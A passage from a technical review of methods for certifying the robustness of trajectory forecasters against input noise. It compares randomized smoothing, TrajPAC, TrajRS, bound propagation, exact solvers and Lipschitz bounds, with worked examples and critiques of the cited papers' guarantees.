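The theorem uses exact quantiles over infinitely many noisy copies, but 100 copies provide only estimates. At σ = 0.08 m and R = 0.1 m, the upper quantile level is 89.4%. The 90th of 100 sorted outputs, the natural estimate, has only a 49% chance of reaching the true 89.4% quantile, so about half the sides of a box built this way would lie too far in.

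The algorithm of Bahari and colleagues doesn't account for this error, and they state no confidence level, so their certified errors are estimates of a guaranteed bound. An average over many test tracks may be fairly accurate, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a single pedestrian's box doesn't have the theorem's guarantee.

The remedy is to use a more extreme output. Sort the n outputs for one coordinate and take the q-th smallest as the upper bound. It reaches the true quantile at level p if at most q − 1 outputs fall below that quantile, and the probability of this is

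$$\sum_{i=0}^{q-1}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

The evaluator picks the smallest q for which the sum reaches the required confidence. (The version printed by Chiang and colleagues runs from 1 to q, which selects a value one place too low. This hardly matters with their 2,000 samples. With 100, it lowers the confidence from 96% to 91% in the σ = 0.08 m case.)

A box for one future position has four sides, and the boxes for 12 positions have 48. For all of them to hold together with 95% confidence, it is enough that each side has at most a 5%/48, or 0.1%, chance of failing. With 100 copies and R = 0.1 m, the upper bounds have to use these outputs:

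| What should hold with 95% confidence | σ = 0.08 m (level 89.4%) | σ = 0.2 m (level 69.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| One bound | 95th of 100 | 78th of 100 |
| The final position's four bounds | 97th | 80th |
| All 48 bounds | 99th | 84th |

The lower bounds use the same positions counted from the other end, such as the 2nd smallest output instead of the 99th. The 95% applies to each pedestrian separately, so up to one in twenty certified tracks in a test set could have a box that is too small on at least one side.

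This allowance widens the box a lot when there are few copies. For a linear forecaster, covering all 48 bounds with 100 copies typically makes the box 71% wider than the exact one at σ = 0.08 m and 94% wider at σ = 0.2 m. With 1,000 copies, the box is about 14% and 26% wider, respectively, and with 10,000 copies it is about 4% and 8% wider.

Smoothed EqMotion has a published FBD of 0.99 m. If its outputs followed a Gaussian distribution, the four-bound allowance would raise this figure to between 1.4 and 1.6 m at 100 copies, depending on σ. Most of that increase would disappear with 10,000 copies, so the easiest way to improve the certificate is to use more copies.

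The forecast itself also has sampling error. The proof covers the exact median, but a car would compute the median of 100 outputs. At σ = 0.2 m, even on a clean track, the computed median has a standard error of 0.44 m per coordinate for the two-point rule and 0.05 m for the line fit. If an altered track puts the exact median at the edge of the box, the computed median will land outside the box about half the time.

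The proof can be adapted to cover the computed median. The median of 100 outputs stays below c with 99% probability if each output has at least a 62% chance of being below c. To ensure that chance is at least 62%, rather than 50%, after a change of R = 0.1 m, the evaluator uses the 79% quantile instead of the 69% quantile at σ = 0.2 m, and the 94% quantile instead of the 89% quantile at σ = 0.08 m. As before, estimating these quantiles requires a separate allowance.

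In *TrajRS*, Zhang and colleagues choose an error limit, such as an ADE of 2 m, and count how many of 10,000 noisy copies of the input lead to a forecast within it. From this count they compute a value p that, with 99.9% confidence, is below the true share of noisy copies that meet the limit. The certified radius for this limit is then σΦ⁻¹(p).

The number of copies limits the certified radius, even if every copy passes. In a test with 1,000 copies and σ = 0.3 m, smoothed versions of the forecasters Trajectron++ and MID had the same certified radius of 0.73 m at every error limit from 2 to 5 m. That is about the largest radius 1,000 copies can certify, so the test gives little information about how much noise either forecaster can tolerate.

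Another difference is that the certificate in *TrajRS* guarantees an acceptable forecast from at least half of the noisy copies, rather than an acceptable combined forecast. This difference is large for a sensitive forecaster, because the median cancels much of the noise in individual copies. With σ = 0.2 m and R = 0.1 m, the smallest FDE limit that the *TrajRS* method could certify for the two-point rule and a steady walker is 5.4 m, compared with 2.5 m from the corner of the median box. For the line fit, the figures are 0.64 m and 0.30 m.

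### Covering the noise of a real tracker

To cover tracker errors of 20 cm per position, the radius has to be 0.6 m instead of 0.1 m, and the number of copies then depends heavily on σ. The smallest numbers that allow any bound with 95% confidence are:

| σ | Upper level at R = 0.6 m | Copies for one bound | Copies for all 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 m | Φ(7.5), about 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 94 trillion | 215 trillion |
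| 0.2 m | Φ(3), 99.87% | 2,218 | 5,084 |
| 0.4 m | Φ(1.5), 93.3% | 44 | 100 |

With these minimum numbers, the bounds are the smallest and largest outputs. At σ = 0.08 m, the guarantee is impractical to compute. At σ = 0.4 m, the 100 copies that Bahari and colleagues use would just be enough, but smoothing with that much noise reduces accuracy, and the box would be large. Their smallest reported FBD at R = 0.1 m is 0.57 m. If the outputs followed a Gaussian distribution, the same forecaster at R = 0.6 m would have an FBD six times as large, or 3.4 m, before allowing for sampling. A box of that size around a pedestrian on the pavement would usually include part of the road.

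### Choosing σ and the effect of the denoiser

The noise that smoothing adds is much larger than the changes it protects against. Over 18 coordinates, σ = 0.08 m amounts to a typical total length of 0.34 m, and σ = 0.4 m to 1.7 m, compared with R = 0.1 m. At the smallest σ, Bahari and colleagues report that smoothing raised the FDE by 1 to 6%, depending on the forecaster. As σ grows, the box shrinks and the forecast becomes less accurate. They give these pairs of values for smoothed EqMotion, to which the last column adds a rough estimate of the certified FDE, the sum of FDE and FBD with the denoiser:

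| FDE | FBD without denoiser | FBD with denoiser | FDE + FBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 m | not reported | 0.99 m | 2.12 m |
| 1.2 m | 1.20 m | 0.78 m | 1.98 m |
| 1.3 m | 0.96 m | 0.65 m | 1.95 m |
| 1.4 m | 0.80 m | 0.57 m | 1.97 m |

The reported certified FDE for the top row is 2.07 m, so the estimate is slightly too high there. The estimate suggests that adding noise until the FDE rises from 1.13 m to 1.3 m lowers the certified error by perhaps 0.15 m, and that beyond this point the loss of accuracy cancels the gain from the smaller box. An evaluator who wants the lowest certified error should therefore look for the σ that minimizes it, while one who needs a box of a given size can choose σ to match. For example, σ = 0.28 m gives smoothed EqMotion an FBD of 0.72 m.

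A larger σ moves the two quantile levels closer to 50%, which narrows the box, but it also spreads the outputs more widely, which widens it. For a linear forecaster these effects cancel exactly, so the box shrinks only if the outputs spread less than in proportion to the noise. This happens if the forecaster has steep slopes in small regions that average out over a wider area, or if the noise hides the person's motion, so that every noisy copy of the input leads to much the same forecast. Bahari and colleagues describe noise hiding the motion in one scene, where the box at σ = 0.32 m is tight but the forecast is relatively poor. They consider 0.16 m a better balance there.

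The denoiser reduces the FBD by about a third at equal FDE. The proof still holds because the theorem works for any function, including the denoiser and forecaster combined. As the denoiser, Bahari and colleagues use a small diffusion model, which learns to undo gradually added noise. They train it on tracks alone, without the forecaster. At run time, it starts from the stage of its noise schedule that matches σ and removes the noise in several passes.

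This denoiser reduces noise of 0.24 m to 0.14 m. A Wiener filter, a standard statistical method, reduces it to 0.16 m, a moving average to 0.18 m and a fitted polynomial to 0.22 m. The denoiser's advantage over these simple filters is modest, and a filter that needs almost no compute might achieve much of the improvement. Bahari and colleagues don't report what bounds the simple filters would give.

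Suppose a denoiser fits a straight line to the nine noisy positions and passes points on this line to the two-point rule. The combination is identical to the line fit, so its FBD at R = 0.1 m is 0.30 m, compared with 2.50 m for the two-point rule alone. It also responds as slowly as the line fit when a pedestrian stops. A learned denoiser similarly has to either remove a sudden change as noise or keep it as real movement, and the certificate doesn't measure how well it distinguishes the two.

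A denoiser's output also differs from the tracks the forecaster was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that this mismatch hurts image classifiers and trains them to withstand it, which significantly improves certified accuracy on three standard image datasets. This training might also work for forecasters, since Bahari and colleagues train the denoiser and the forecaster separately.

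Without a denoiser, the cost of large σ varies greatly. Schumann and colleagues computed no bounds for their smoothed vehicle forecasters, but the clean ADEs with position noise, in metres, show what happens at noise levels suited to larger radii:

| Forecaster and dataset | No smoothing | σ = 0.25 m | σ = 0.5 m | σ = 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 | 0.471 | 0.546 | 0.676 |
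| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 | 0.341 | 0.520 | 0.614 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 | 1.420 | 1.937 | 6.576 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 | 1.504 | 2.308 | 3.541 |

At σ = 0.5 m, the error rises by 15% for Trajectron++ on L-GAP but more than quadruples for both forecasters on rounD. Training with the noise lowers ADAPT's ADE on rounD at σ = 0.5 m from 2.308 to 1.420 m, still well above the unsmoothed 0.537 m. Chiang and colleagues likewise found that an object detector trained without noise depended on denoising. Its average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false alarms, was 32% with a denoiser and 9% without.

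For the bound to cover every pedestrian's track instead of only the target's, noise must be added to all the tracks. The formula for the levels stays the same, but the forecasts also vary with the neighbours' noise, so smoothed EqMotion's FBD is larger (1.21 m instead of 0.99 m).

### Computing time

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time needed for prediction and certification as the method's main weakness. The added time is moderate for pedestrian forecasters, whose inputs are tiny compared with images. Bahari and colleagues measured 0.07 s per forecast for EqMotion and 0.1 s for its smoothed version with 100 copies, both on one NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card. The card processes the copies in parallel, so 100 forecasts take only about 42% longer than one.

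This advantage shrinks once the copies fill the card. If the extra time grew in proportion to the number of copies, 10,000 copies would take about 3 s, which is too slow for a car that needs a forecast several times per second. A test set of 1,000 tracks would take about 50 minutes. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 copies per track and limited their main tests to 500 tracks because of the sampling time.

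But the car can use fewer noisy copies than the evaluator. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to certify a photograph from the large ImageNet collection, which took 110 s, but only 100 to classify one, which took 0.15 s. A forecaster could run with 100 copies on the road while the evaluator certifies it beforehand with 10,000, provided that the bound includes the margin for a median of 100 copies. If the car needs a box around each new forecast while driving, it has to compute the quantiles on the spot, and using only 100 copies to save time makes the bounds wider.

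## Bounding the original forecaster without smoothing it

A certificate from smoothing covers only the smoothed forecaster. If a car already runs the original network, or cannot compute 100 forecasts per pedestrian in time, the evaluator needs a bound on the original network. One approach samples altered inputs and fits a simple model to the results. It works on any forecaster, but its bound does not cover the whole perturbation set. Methods that analyse the network's layers cover the whole set but scale poorly to large networks.

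### TrajPAC: a linear model fitted to samples

In *TrajPAC*, Zhang and colleagues let every coordinate of every pedestrian's track change by up to r, usually 3 cm, and then proceed as follows:

1. Draw thousands of altered inputs uniformly from this box, run the forecaster on each and record the ADE.
2. Fit a linear function of the input coordinates to these errors, making the largest gap λ between the function and any sampled error as small as possible.
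3. Find the function's maximum over the box by moving each coordinate to whichever end raises it, and add λ.
4. If the sum is below a chosen limit, answer "yes, robust". Otherwise, look for a real violation among the samples and at the input where the linear function peaks. The answer is "no" if there is one and "unknown" if there isn't.

The ADE limit is 1 m for label robustness (distance from the true future) and 0.5 m for pure robustness (distance from the nearest forecast that the model could produce for the clean track). The experiments use best-of-20 versions of both, so only one of the 20 futures forecast for the altered track has to be within the limit.

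With H observed positions and N neighbours, the required number of samples is

$$K \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + 2H(N+1) + 1\right).$$

Then, with confidence of at least 1 − η, the linear function is within λ of the error for all but a share ε of random inputs from the box. Zhang and colleagues set both ε and η to 1%. At these settings, the method needs about 4,300 samples for one pedestrian with eight observed positions and about 33,100 for a group of ten. To reduce the number of samples needed for crowds, they first use ordinary regression to find the most influential coordinates and then refit only those. In total they draw 42,000 samples per scene for Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, 32,000 for MemoNet and 7,000 for MID.

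The reported running time of seconds covers only the fitting. At the published sampling rates, generating the forecasts takes about 13 minutes per scene for Trajectron++ and 14 hours for MID.

The main test uses 15 tracks from ETH/UCY. The last two columns count the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown", in that order:

| Forecaster | Clean best-of-20 ADE | Label robustness | Pure robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
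| Trajectron++ | 0.43 m | 8 / 4 / 3 | 8 / 1 / 6 |
| MemoNet | 0.40 m | 11 / 2 / 2 | 14 / 0 / 1 |
| AgentFormer | 0.39 m | 1 / 13 / 1 | 6 / 3 / 6 |
| MID | 0.30 m | 5 / 8 / 2 | 13 / 1 / 1 |

AgentFormer and MemoNet are almost equally accurate on clean input, but AgentFormer has one label-robust track and MemoNet has 11. MID has the lowest error on clean input but still fails on eight tracks.

Some of these differences depend on the limit and the radius. On one track, MemoNet passes the 1 m limit with a bound of 0.98 m, while Trajectron++ gets "unknown" with 1.01 m. When r grows to 10 cm, the order reverses, with bounds of 1.49 m for MemoNet and 1.12 m for Trajectron++. An evaluator should therefore report the bounds along with the yes-or-no answers.

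As a check, Zhang and colleagues ran gradient attacks on Trajectron++ and AgentFormer and found no violation on any track marked "yes". This only weakly supports the "yes" results, because the same attacks found only 6 of the 17 label-robustness violations that TrajPAC had found for these two models. Part of the difference may come from the forecasters' randomness. Over tens of thousands of samples, a forecaster will draw a few unusually poor sets of 20 futures, and TrajPAC counts each as a violation even if altering the track did little to cause it.

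The coefficients of the linear function also show which observed positions affect the error most. Recent positions usually matter more than old ones, and the pedestrian's own track usually matters more than the neighbours'. In one scene, the two most influential neighbours for MemoNet walk towards the pedestrian, while those for Trajectron++ walk away. An evaluator can use the coefficients to choose a few positions to attack.

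### What "probably approximately correct" leaves uncovered

The PAC in TrajPAC stands for "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to the 1% chance that the samples were unrepresentative, and "approximately" refers to the 1% of altered inputs for which the bound may fail. Bahari and colleagues object that the guarantee depends on the noise distribution used for sampling, that it often needs more than 30,000 samples, and that it is only probabilistic.

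The objection about the distribution is correct, and the uncovered 1% of the box can contain every error a tracker makes. Suppose a tracker's errors never exceed 1.5 cm per coordinate, half of TrajPAC's limit. For one pedestrian with 16 coordinates, these errors fill only 1/2¹⁶, or 0.0015%, of the box, and 42,000 uniform samples would include fewer than one of them on average. The theorem doesn't exclude a network that fails for these small changes while working for larger ones, although a real network is unlikely to behave this way.

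Uniform sampling also rarely reaches the corners of the box, where sensitive forecasters tend to have their worst inputs. Suppose the worst inputs occur only when all four coordinates of the last two positions lie in a particular tenth of their range. Only one sample in 10,000 would be such an input, but an attacker or a persistent tracker fault could produce one every time.

Smoothing with 100 copies gives only estimated bounds, and a tight certificate with a stated confidence takes closer to 10,000, which weakens the objection about sample numbers. It is more relevant to compare TrajPAC with a simple test. If 459 random inputs all stay within the error limit, an evaluator can say with 99% confidence that at most 1% of such inputs exceed it, which is the same kind of conclusion as TrajPAC's "yes". Unlike this test, TrajPAC's linear function also estimates errors between and beyond the samples,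 which can expose worse inputs. For MemoNet at r = 10 cm, it led to an input with an error of 1.19 m, while the largest sampled error was 1.14 m.

Smoothing is probabilistic too, but only because it estimates quantiles from samples. TrajPAC's bound can miss inputs even when its samples were representative.

The linear fit is also poorly suited to pure robustness. For a forecaster without randomness, the distance from the clean forecast is zero at the clean track and grows in every direction. A small change to the track and the opposite change move the forecast about equally far, so the best linear fit is nearly flat and the bound depends mainly on the largest sampled distance. For the two-point rule with r = 3 cm, the largest final distance among 12,000 samples is typically 0.99 m, but the true maximum is 1.06 m. Fitting linear functions to the predicted coordinates instead of the distance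 would avoid this problem.

### Carrying intervals through a network

An evaluator who has the network's weights can trace all allowed inputs through it at once. Take a cautious forecaster that expects a pedestrian's next step to be as long as the shorter of the last two. If the latest step is u and the one before it v, a single ReLU unit is enough to compute this:

$$o = u - \text{ReLU}(u - v)$$

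Both steps measure 0.5 m, and noise can change each by up to 0.1 m, so u and v lie between 0.4 and 0.6 m. The true range of o is also 0.4 to 0.6 m.

Interval propagation bounds each quantity separately, so it doesn't account for u appearing in both terms of o. The difference u − v lies between −0.2 and 0.2 m, so the ReLU output lies between 0 and 0.2 m. Subtracting this from u gives a range of 0.2 to 0.6 m for o, twice the true width. For o to reach 0.2 m, u would have to be 0.4 m and u − v would have to be 0.2 m. That would make v 0.2 m, which the noise doesn't allow.

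The excess grows when each prediction becomes an input for the next. The computed interval is 0 to 0.6 m for the second predicted step and −0.4 to 0.6 m for the third, which includes walking backwards. By the twelfth step, the interval is 75 m wide, although the true range is still 0.4 to 0.6 m. Recurrent forecasters feed their output back in this way, so they are difficult to bound with interval methods.

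Linear bound propagation keeps some of the lost information. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and expresses the output bounds in terms of the original inputs. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 0.2)/2. Substituting z = u − v gives

$$o \ge u - \frac{u - v + 0.2}{2} = \frac{u + v}{2} - 0.1 \ge 0.3,$$

so the range narrows to 0.3 to 0.6 m. This is the idea behind the CROWN method. Its refinement α-CROWN also adjusts the slope of the lower line to tighten the result, as LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain. They note that current tools compute with rounded numbers, so even these proofs hold only up to rounding error.

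An exact solver handles the two states of the ReLU separately. If u is larger than v, the output is v; otherwise it is u. Both cases give 0.4 to 0.6 m, the true range. In larger networks, good solvers rule out many on-off patterns together instead of checking each one.

Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Interval and linear bounds are sound but not complete. In the example, neither can prove that the predicted step is always at least 0.35 m, though this is true.

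### What current verification tools can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that support much more than plain ReLU networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting and accepts recurrent networks and transformers, which are built on attention layers. PyRAT, which placed third, also supports both. The competition's networks range from 100 to 138 million parameters, but parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Some tasks for the largest network, an image classifier, change only one pixel, and an image generator with up to 68 million parameters has only five inputs.

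Attention layers remain hard to bound. The vision transformer benchmark uses networks cut to two or three layers with three attention heads each, with one standard type of layer replaced by a simpler one. These networks have at most 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of clean images correctly.

None of the 25 scored benchmarks is a trajectory forecaster. The most similar are networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from a series of sensor readings. They take 400 to 800 inputs, far more than the 18 coordinates of a single pedestrian's track, and have up to 262,000 parameters. Random outputs need not prevent verification either. The image generator's five inputs include four random numbers, which the verifier limits to a small range like any other input. The same approach could work for the random code in a forecaster, and the guarantee would cover codes within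 that range.

An exact solver has verified a motion predictor for highway driving. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, studied networks that use 84 inputs to predict a car's own sideways velocity and acceleration. They computed the largest average sideways velocity that each network could suggest towards a lane occupied by another vehicle:

| Network | Largest velocity | Solving time |
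|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 neurons | 0.69 m/s | 5 s |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 min |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 s |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 min |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 h |
| 4 × 60 | not found | time-out |

These networks are tiny, and they predict an immediate action rather than positions over several seconds. But the solver had to cover all traffic situations with a car on the left, a much larger set than the small changes around one recorded track. Solvers have also improved since 2017.

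Although the solver couldn't find the maximum velocity for the largest network, it proved in 3.1 hours that the velocity never exceeds 3 m/s. An evaluator can likewise check whether the final error can exceed an acceptable limit without finding its exact maximum. Since straight-line distance is not a linear function, the solver can bound the error in eight evenly spaced directions, which overstates the distance by at most 8%.

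Bahari and colleagues reject verification methods because they "cannot scale to common neural networks". This is probably right for the largest forecasters, and *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) likewise calls direct verification of planners with millions of neurons intractable. But a small forecaster with 18 inputs and a 0.1 m radius is much easier to verify, and the competition results give reason to try verification there.

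### Lipschitz bounds

The Lipschitz constant L is the forecaster's largest slope and generalises the weight length ‖w‖ of the linear forecasters. An input change of length R moves the forecast by at most LR, so the certified FDE is the nominal FDE plus LR.

The simplest upper bound on a network's L is the product of its layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch its input. In the cautious forecaster, the first layer turns (u, v) into (u, u − v) and has norm 1.62. The output layer subtracts the second value from the first and has norm 1.41. The product is 2.29, but the true constant is 1, because the shorter of two steps can't change by more than the input does. Over 12 predicted steps, the product grows to about 90,000, while the true constant for the predicted step length remains 1.

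According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the product exceeds the true constant partly because it must hold for any activation with slopes between −1 and 1, whereas ReLU has slopes between 0 and 1. If the example used an absolute value instead of ReLU, the true constant would be 2.24 and the product would be nearly exact.

The product also assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is the one the next layer stretches most. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes Virmaux and Scaman's result that, for very wide layers whose main directions are random and independent, only 1/π of the stretch carries over from one layer to the next, even with the most favourable ReLU pattern. If each layer stretches one direction far more than the rest, the product for five layers is therefore about π⁴, or 97, times too large.

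*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) measures the excess on networks trained on images. For one network, the product is 998, a tighter method gives an upper bound of 407, and the largest slope observed on the data is 28. The true constant lies between 28 and 407, so the product is between 2.5 and 36 times too large. For a forecaster with these values and R = 0.1 m, the product would bound the shift at 100 m and the tighter method at 41 m, both too large to be of any use to a planner.

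Networks with attention may have no finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard layers have one, except for attention layers. An evaluator can still bound the slope within a small ball of inputs, but that again requires tracing the ball through the network.

Brau and colleagues recommend building the limit into the network. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and a single forecast is enough to compute a guarantee. A constant of 1 is too small for trajectory forecasting, because any forecaster that correctly extends every steady walk from nine observed positions to 12 steps ahead needs a constant of at least 2.09, the value for the line fit. A designer could multiply the network's output by 3, which would limit the shift to 0.3 m at R = 0.1 m and to 1.8 m at R = 0.6 m. The network would have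 to learn to forecast accurately under this limit, and it would respond slowly to sudden stops for the same reason as the line fit.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Model covered | What the guarantee covers | Limit on the change | Cost per track | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | Smoothed version of any forecaster | Every allowed change, with a chosen confidence | Euclidean | About 10,000 forecasts | Up to 41% too high for linear forecasters, before sampling allowance |
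| TrajPAC | Any original forecaster | All but a share ε of random changes, with confidence 1 − η | Per coordinate | 7,000 to 42,000 forecasts | On average 0.20 to 0.38 m above the largest sampled error (label robustness) |
| Interval propagation | Original, if the tool supports its layers | Every allowed change | Per coordinate | A few forecasts | Very loose in deep or recurrent networks |
| Linear bounds | Original, if the tool supports its layers | Every allowed change | Per coordinate | Moderate | Usually much tighter than intervals |
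| Exact solver | Small original networks | Every allowed change | Usually per coordinate | Seconds to hours, or no result | Exact |
| Product of layer norms | Original without standard attention | Every allowed change | Euclidean | Almost none | Often many times too high |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | New network trained for the purpose | Every allowed change | Euclidean | One forecast | Depends on the constant chosen |

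The evaluator has to convert the limits before comparing two of these figures. TrajPAC's limit of 3 cm per coordinate allows a total change of up to 12 cm for one pedestrian with eight positions, and up to 38 cm for a group of ten. A smoothing certificate therefore needs R = 0.12 m or R = 0.38 m, respectively, to cover the same inputs.

For a small network, it is sensible to try linear bounds first, then run an exact solver on the tracks they leave undecided. For a large forecaster that can't be changed, an evaluator can combine a strong attack with TrajPAC, but should describe the result as a statement about random noise. If a safety argument needs a bound for every allowed input and the network is too large to verify, the team has to smooth the model or train a new one with a limited slope.

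## Certifying forecasters that predict several futures

A driver waiting to turn left across the path of a self-driving car may go now or let the self-driving car pass first, and the observed track fits both. Suppose a forecaster runs on many noisy copies of this track. In 60% of the forecasts the turning car stays where it is, and in 40% it completes the turn and ends 10 m away. The mean end point is 4 m into the turn, in the self-driving car's lane, where no driver would choose to stop. The median end point is the waiting position, so the forecast leaves out the turn, which can only widen the box around the waiting position.

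Displacement error doesn't measure this problem. The distance from the truth to an averaged point never exceeds the average distance from the truth to the original points, so averaging incompatible futures can even lower the ADE. In their smoothing study, Schumann and colleagues sample several futures for each of 20 noisy copies of the input, then average the 20 first samples to get the first smoothed future. If each sample has a 40% chance of being a turn, all 20 are the same maneuver about once in 27,000 cases. Almost every smoothed future then lies between waiting and turning.

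### What the guarantee should cover

Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the final positions of the k predicted futures. An evaluator can bound the worst case of the best future or of every future:

$$\max_{\lVert r\rVert\le R}\;\min_{j}\lVert f_j(x+r)-y\rVert \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{\lVert r\rVert\le R}\;\max_{j}\lVert f_j(x+r)-y\rVert$$

For a forecaster that draws its futures at random, the evaluator can instead choose a region and bound the probability that a draw lands in it:

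$$\min_{\lVert r\rVert\le R}\;\Pr\left[f(x+r)\in\text{region}\right]$$

These guarantees can lead to opposite verdicts on the same forecast. If the forecaster predicts both waiting and turning, and the driver waits, the best-of-2 error is zero and the largest error is 10 m. The best-of-2 error leaves out a false alarm that might make the self-driving car brake, while the largest error counts justified uncertainty as error. A region with one part around each outcome avoids both problems, but someone has to decide where those parts lie.

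### The best of twenty futures

Bahari and colleagues treat a forecaster with k futures as a model with k times as many outputs. They apply the median bound to each future separately and compute a certified FDE for each. The future with the lowest certified FDE supplies the score. For smoothed EqMotion, this gives:

| | One future | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| FDE | 1.13 m | 0.39 m |
| FBD | 0.99 m | 0.64 m |
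| Certified FDE | 2.07 m | 1.38 m |

With twenty attempts, the FDE falls by 65% but the certified FDE by only 33%. Both fall by about the same number of metres, so the difference between them, which is the margin for input noise, grows only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.99 m.

That margin is surprisingly large compared with an FBD of 0.64 m. If each forecast lay at the centre of its box, the certified FDE could exceed the FDE by at most the FBD. Either the forecasts are off-centre in their boxes, or the FDE of 0.39 m and the certified FDE of 1.38 m come from different predicted futures.

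The lowest certified FDE is a valid bound on the worst-case best-of-k error, because the best future for an altered track is at least as good as the selected one. But the bound is useful only if each numbered future represents the same behaviour for every noisy copy, and Bahari and colleagues rely on this. If future 3 is a turn for some copies and a wait for others, its median has the same defect as before and its box becomes very wide. An evaluator can check for this by plotting the end points of one numbered future over all noisy copies and looking for separate clumps.

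The selection makes the score look better than it should because it uses the true end point, and it also favours futures with small boxes. Bahari and colleagues attribute the smaller FBD to each future focusing on one behaviour, but the selection could also cause part of the drop. The average FBD over all 20 futures would help separate the two effects.

A crude forecaster shows how much 20 attempts can achieve. Fit a straight line to the nine observed positions, and place 20 end points in a 4 by 5 grid around its end, 1 m apart. For pedestrians who end up evenly spread over the 20 m² that this grid covers, the nearest point is 0.38 m away on average. At R = 0.1 m the line fit has an FBD of 0.30 m, so the certified best-of-20 FDE averages at most 0.68 m. That is half of EqMotion's figure, although the forecast says only that the person will be somewhere in a 20 m² area. (People who leave the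 area would raise the average on real data.)

A car on the road can't make this selection. It could keep all 20 boxes, but if they were squares with the reported FBD and didn't overlap, they would cover 16 m², compared with 2 m² for the single-future box. It could instead keep only the most probable future, but a small change in the input may alter which future that is, and the boxes don't account for that.

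Certifying more futures also requires more noisy copies. Boxes for 20 futures over 12 steps have 960 sides. At σ = 0.08 m and R = 0.1 m, each side would have to use the smallest or largest of the 100 outputs for all 960 to hold together with 95% confidence.

### TrajRS: counting acceptable forecasts

In *TrajRS*, Zhang and colleagues fix an error limit s and ask whether the forecast's error stays within it. "Robustness for the optimal prediction" means that the best of k futures is within s of the true path for every allowed change to the input. "Robustness for all possible predictions" requires the same of every future the model can produce. They concede that the second definition does not suit some models well, because many recent forecasters are designed to predict futures that go in different directions.

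Both certificates use the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is again the lower confidence limit on the share of noisy copies that give an acceptable result. R is the distance at which that share could fall to one half. For example, R is 0.84σ when p = 80%. The evaluator needs the true path to decide what is acceptable, so a car can't compute either certificate while driving.

In practice, "all" means nearly all. For each of 1,000 noisy copies, the test draws 1,000 futures and allows at most one to exceed the limit, which gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of the model's futures are within it. If a dangerous future has a probability of 0.1%, a given copy would still pass about three times in four. The procedure takes a million forecasts for a single track.

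#### Accuracy and certified safety rate

The main experiment certifies the best of 20 futures on 500 tracks from each of ETH/UCY and Stanford Drone, with 10,000 noisy copies per track. To produce the smoothed forecast, TrajRS pools all the predicted paths, sorts them into 20 clusters and takes the medoid of each, which is the path with the smallest total distance to the others in its cluster. The medoid closest to the true path is the forecast. On ETH/UCY, this gives the following best-of-20 ADEs:

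| Forecaster | Original | σ = 0.1 m | σ = 0.4 m | σ = 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.29 m | 0.28 m | 0.27 m | 0.26 m |
| AgentFormer | 0.28 m | 0.14 m | 0.26 m | 0.41 m |
| MID | 0.27 m | 0.21 m | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
| MemoNet | 0.21 m | 0.23 m | 0.39 m | 0.59 m |

Trajectron++'s apparent gain in accuracy when its input has 1 m of noise is hard to believe, because noise of that size would scatter the end of a line fitted to eight positions by about 2.4 m in each coordinate. Zhang and colleagues credit the clustering with removing stray predictions. A likelier reason is that the 20 medoids spread over a wide cloud of forecasts, much like the points of the grid, and the error is measured from the medoid nearest the true path. On Stanford Drone, MID's error also falls as the noise grows, from 8.56 pixels at σ = 1 pixel to 5.94 at σ = 10.

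The certified safety rate is the share of test tracks on which the smoothed forecast's error is within the limit s and the certified radius is at least r. On ETH/UCY the limit is an ADE of 2 m, seven to ten times the original models' average error, so only gross failures exceed it. As r grows, the rate declines slowly and then drops sharply. Until that drop, it stays above the original models' rate under a gradient attack, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that smoothing makes the forecasters more robust.

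#### The returned path has no certificate

The comparison with the original models is not fully direct, because the attack tests their forecasts themselves, while the certificate for the smoothed models covers only the share of acceptable noisy copies, not the medoid that TrajRS returns.

The certificate can hold even when the medoid's error exceeds the limit. Take a forecaster with one future per copy, an FDE limit of 2 m and σ = 0.4 m. For the recorded track, 40% of the noisy copies give an end point 1.9 m to the left of the truth, 40% give one 1.9 m to the right, and 20% give one 2.5 m ahead. The medoid is one of the side points, with an acceptable error of 1.9 m, and the certified radius is 0.34 m. A change within this radius could lower the share of acceptable forecasts from 80% to 51%. The certificate would still hold, but the medoid would now be the point 2.5 m ahead, because the other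 49% of the forecasts are concentrated there. The algorithm checks that the medoid is within the limit only for the recorded track.

#### One radius for each person or for the whole scene

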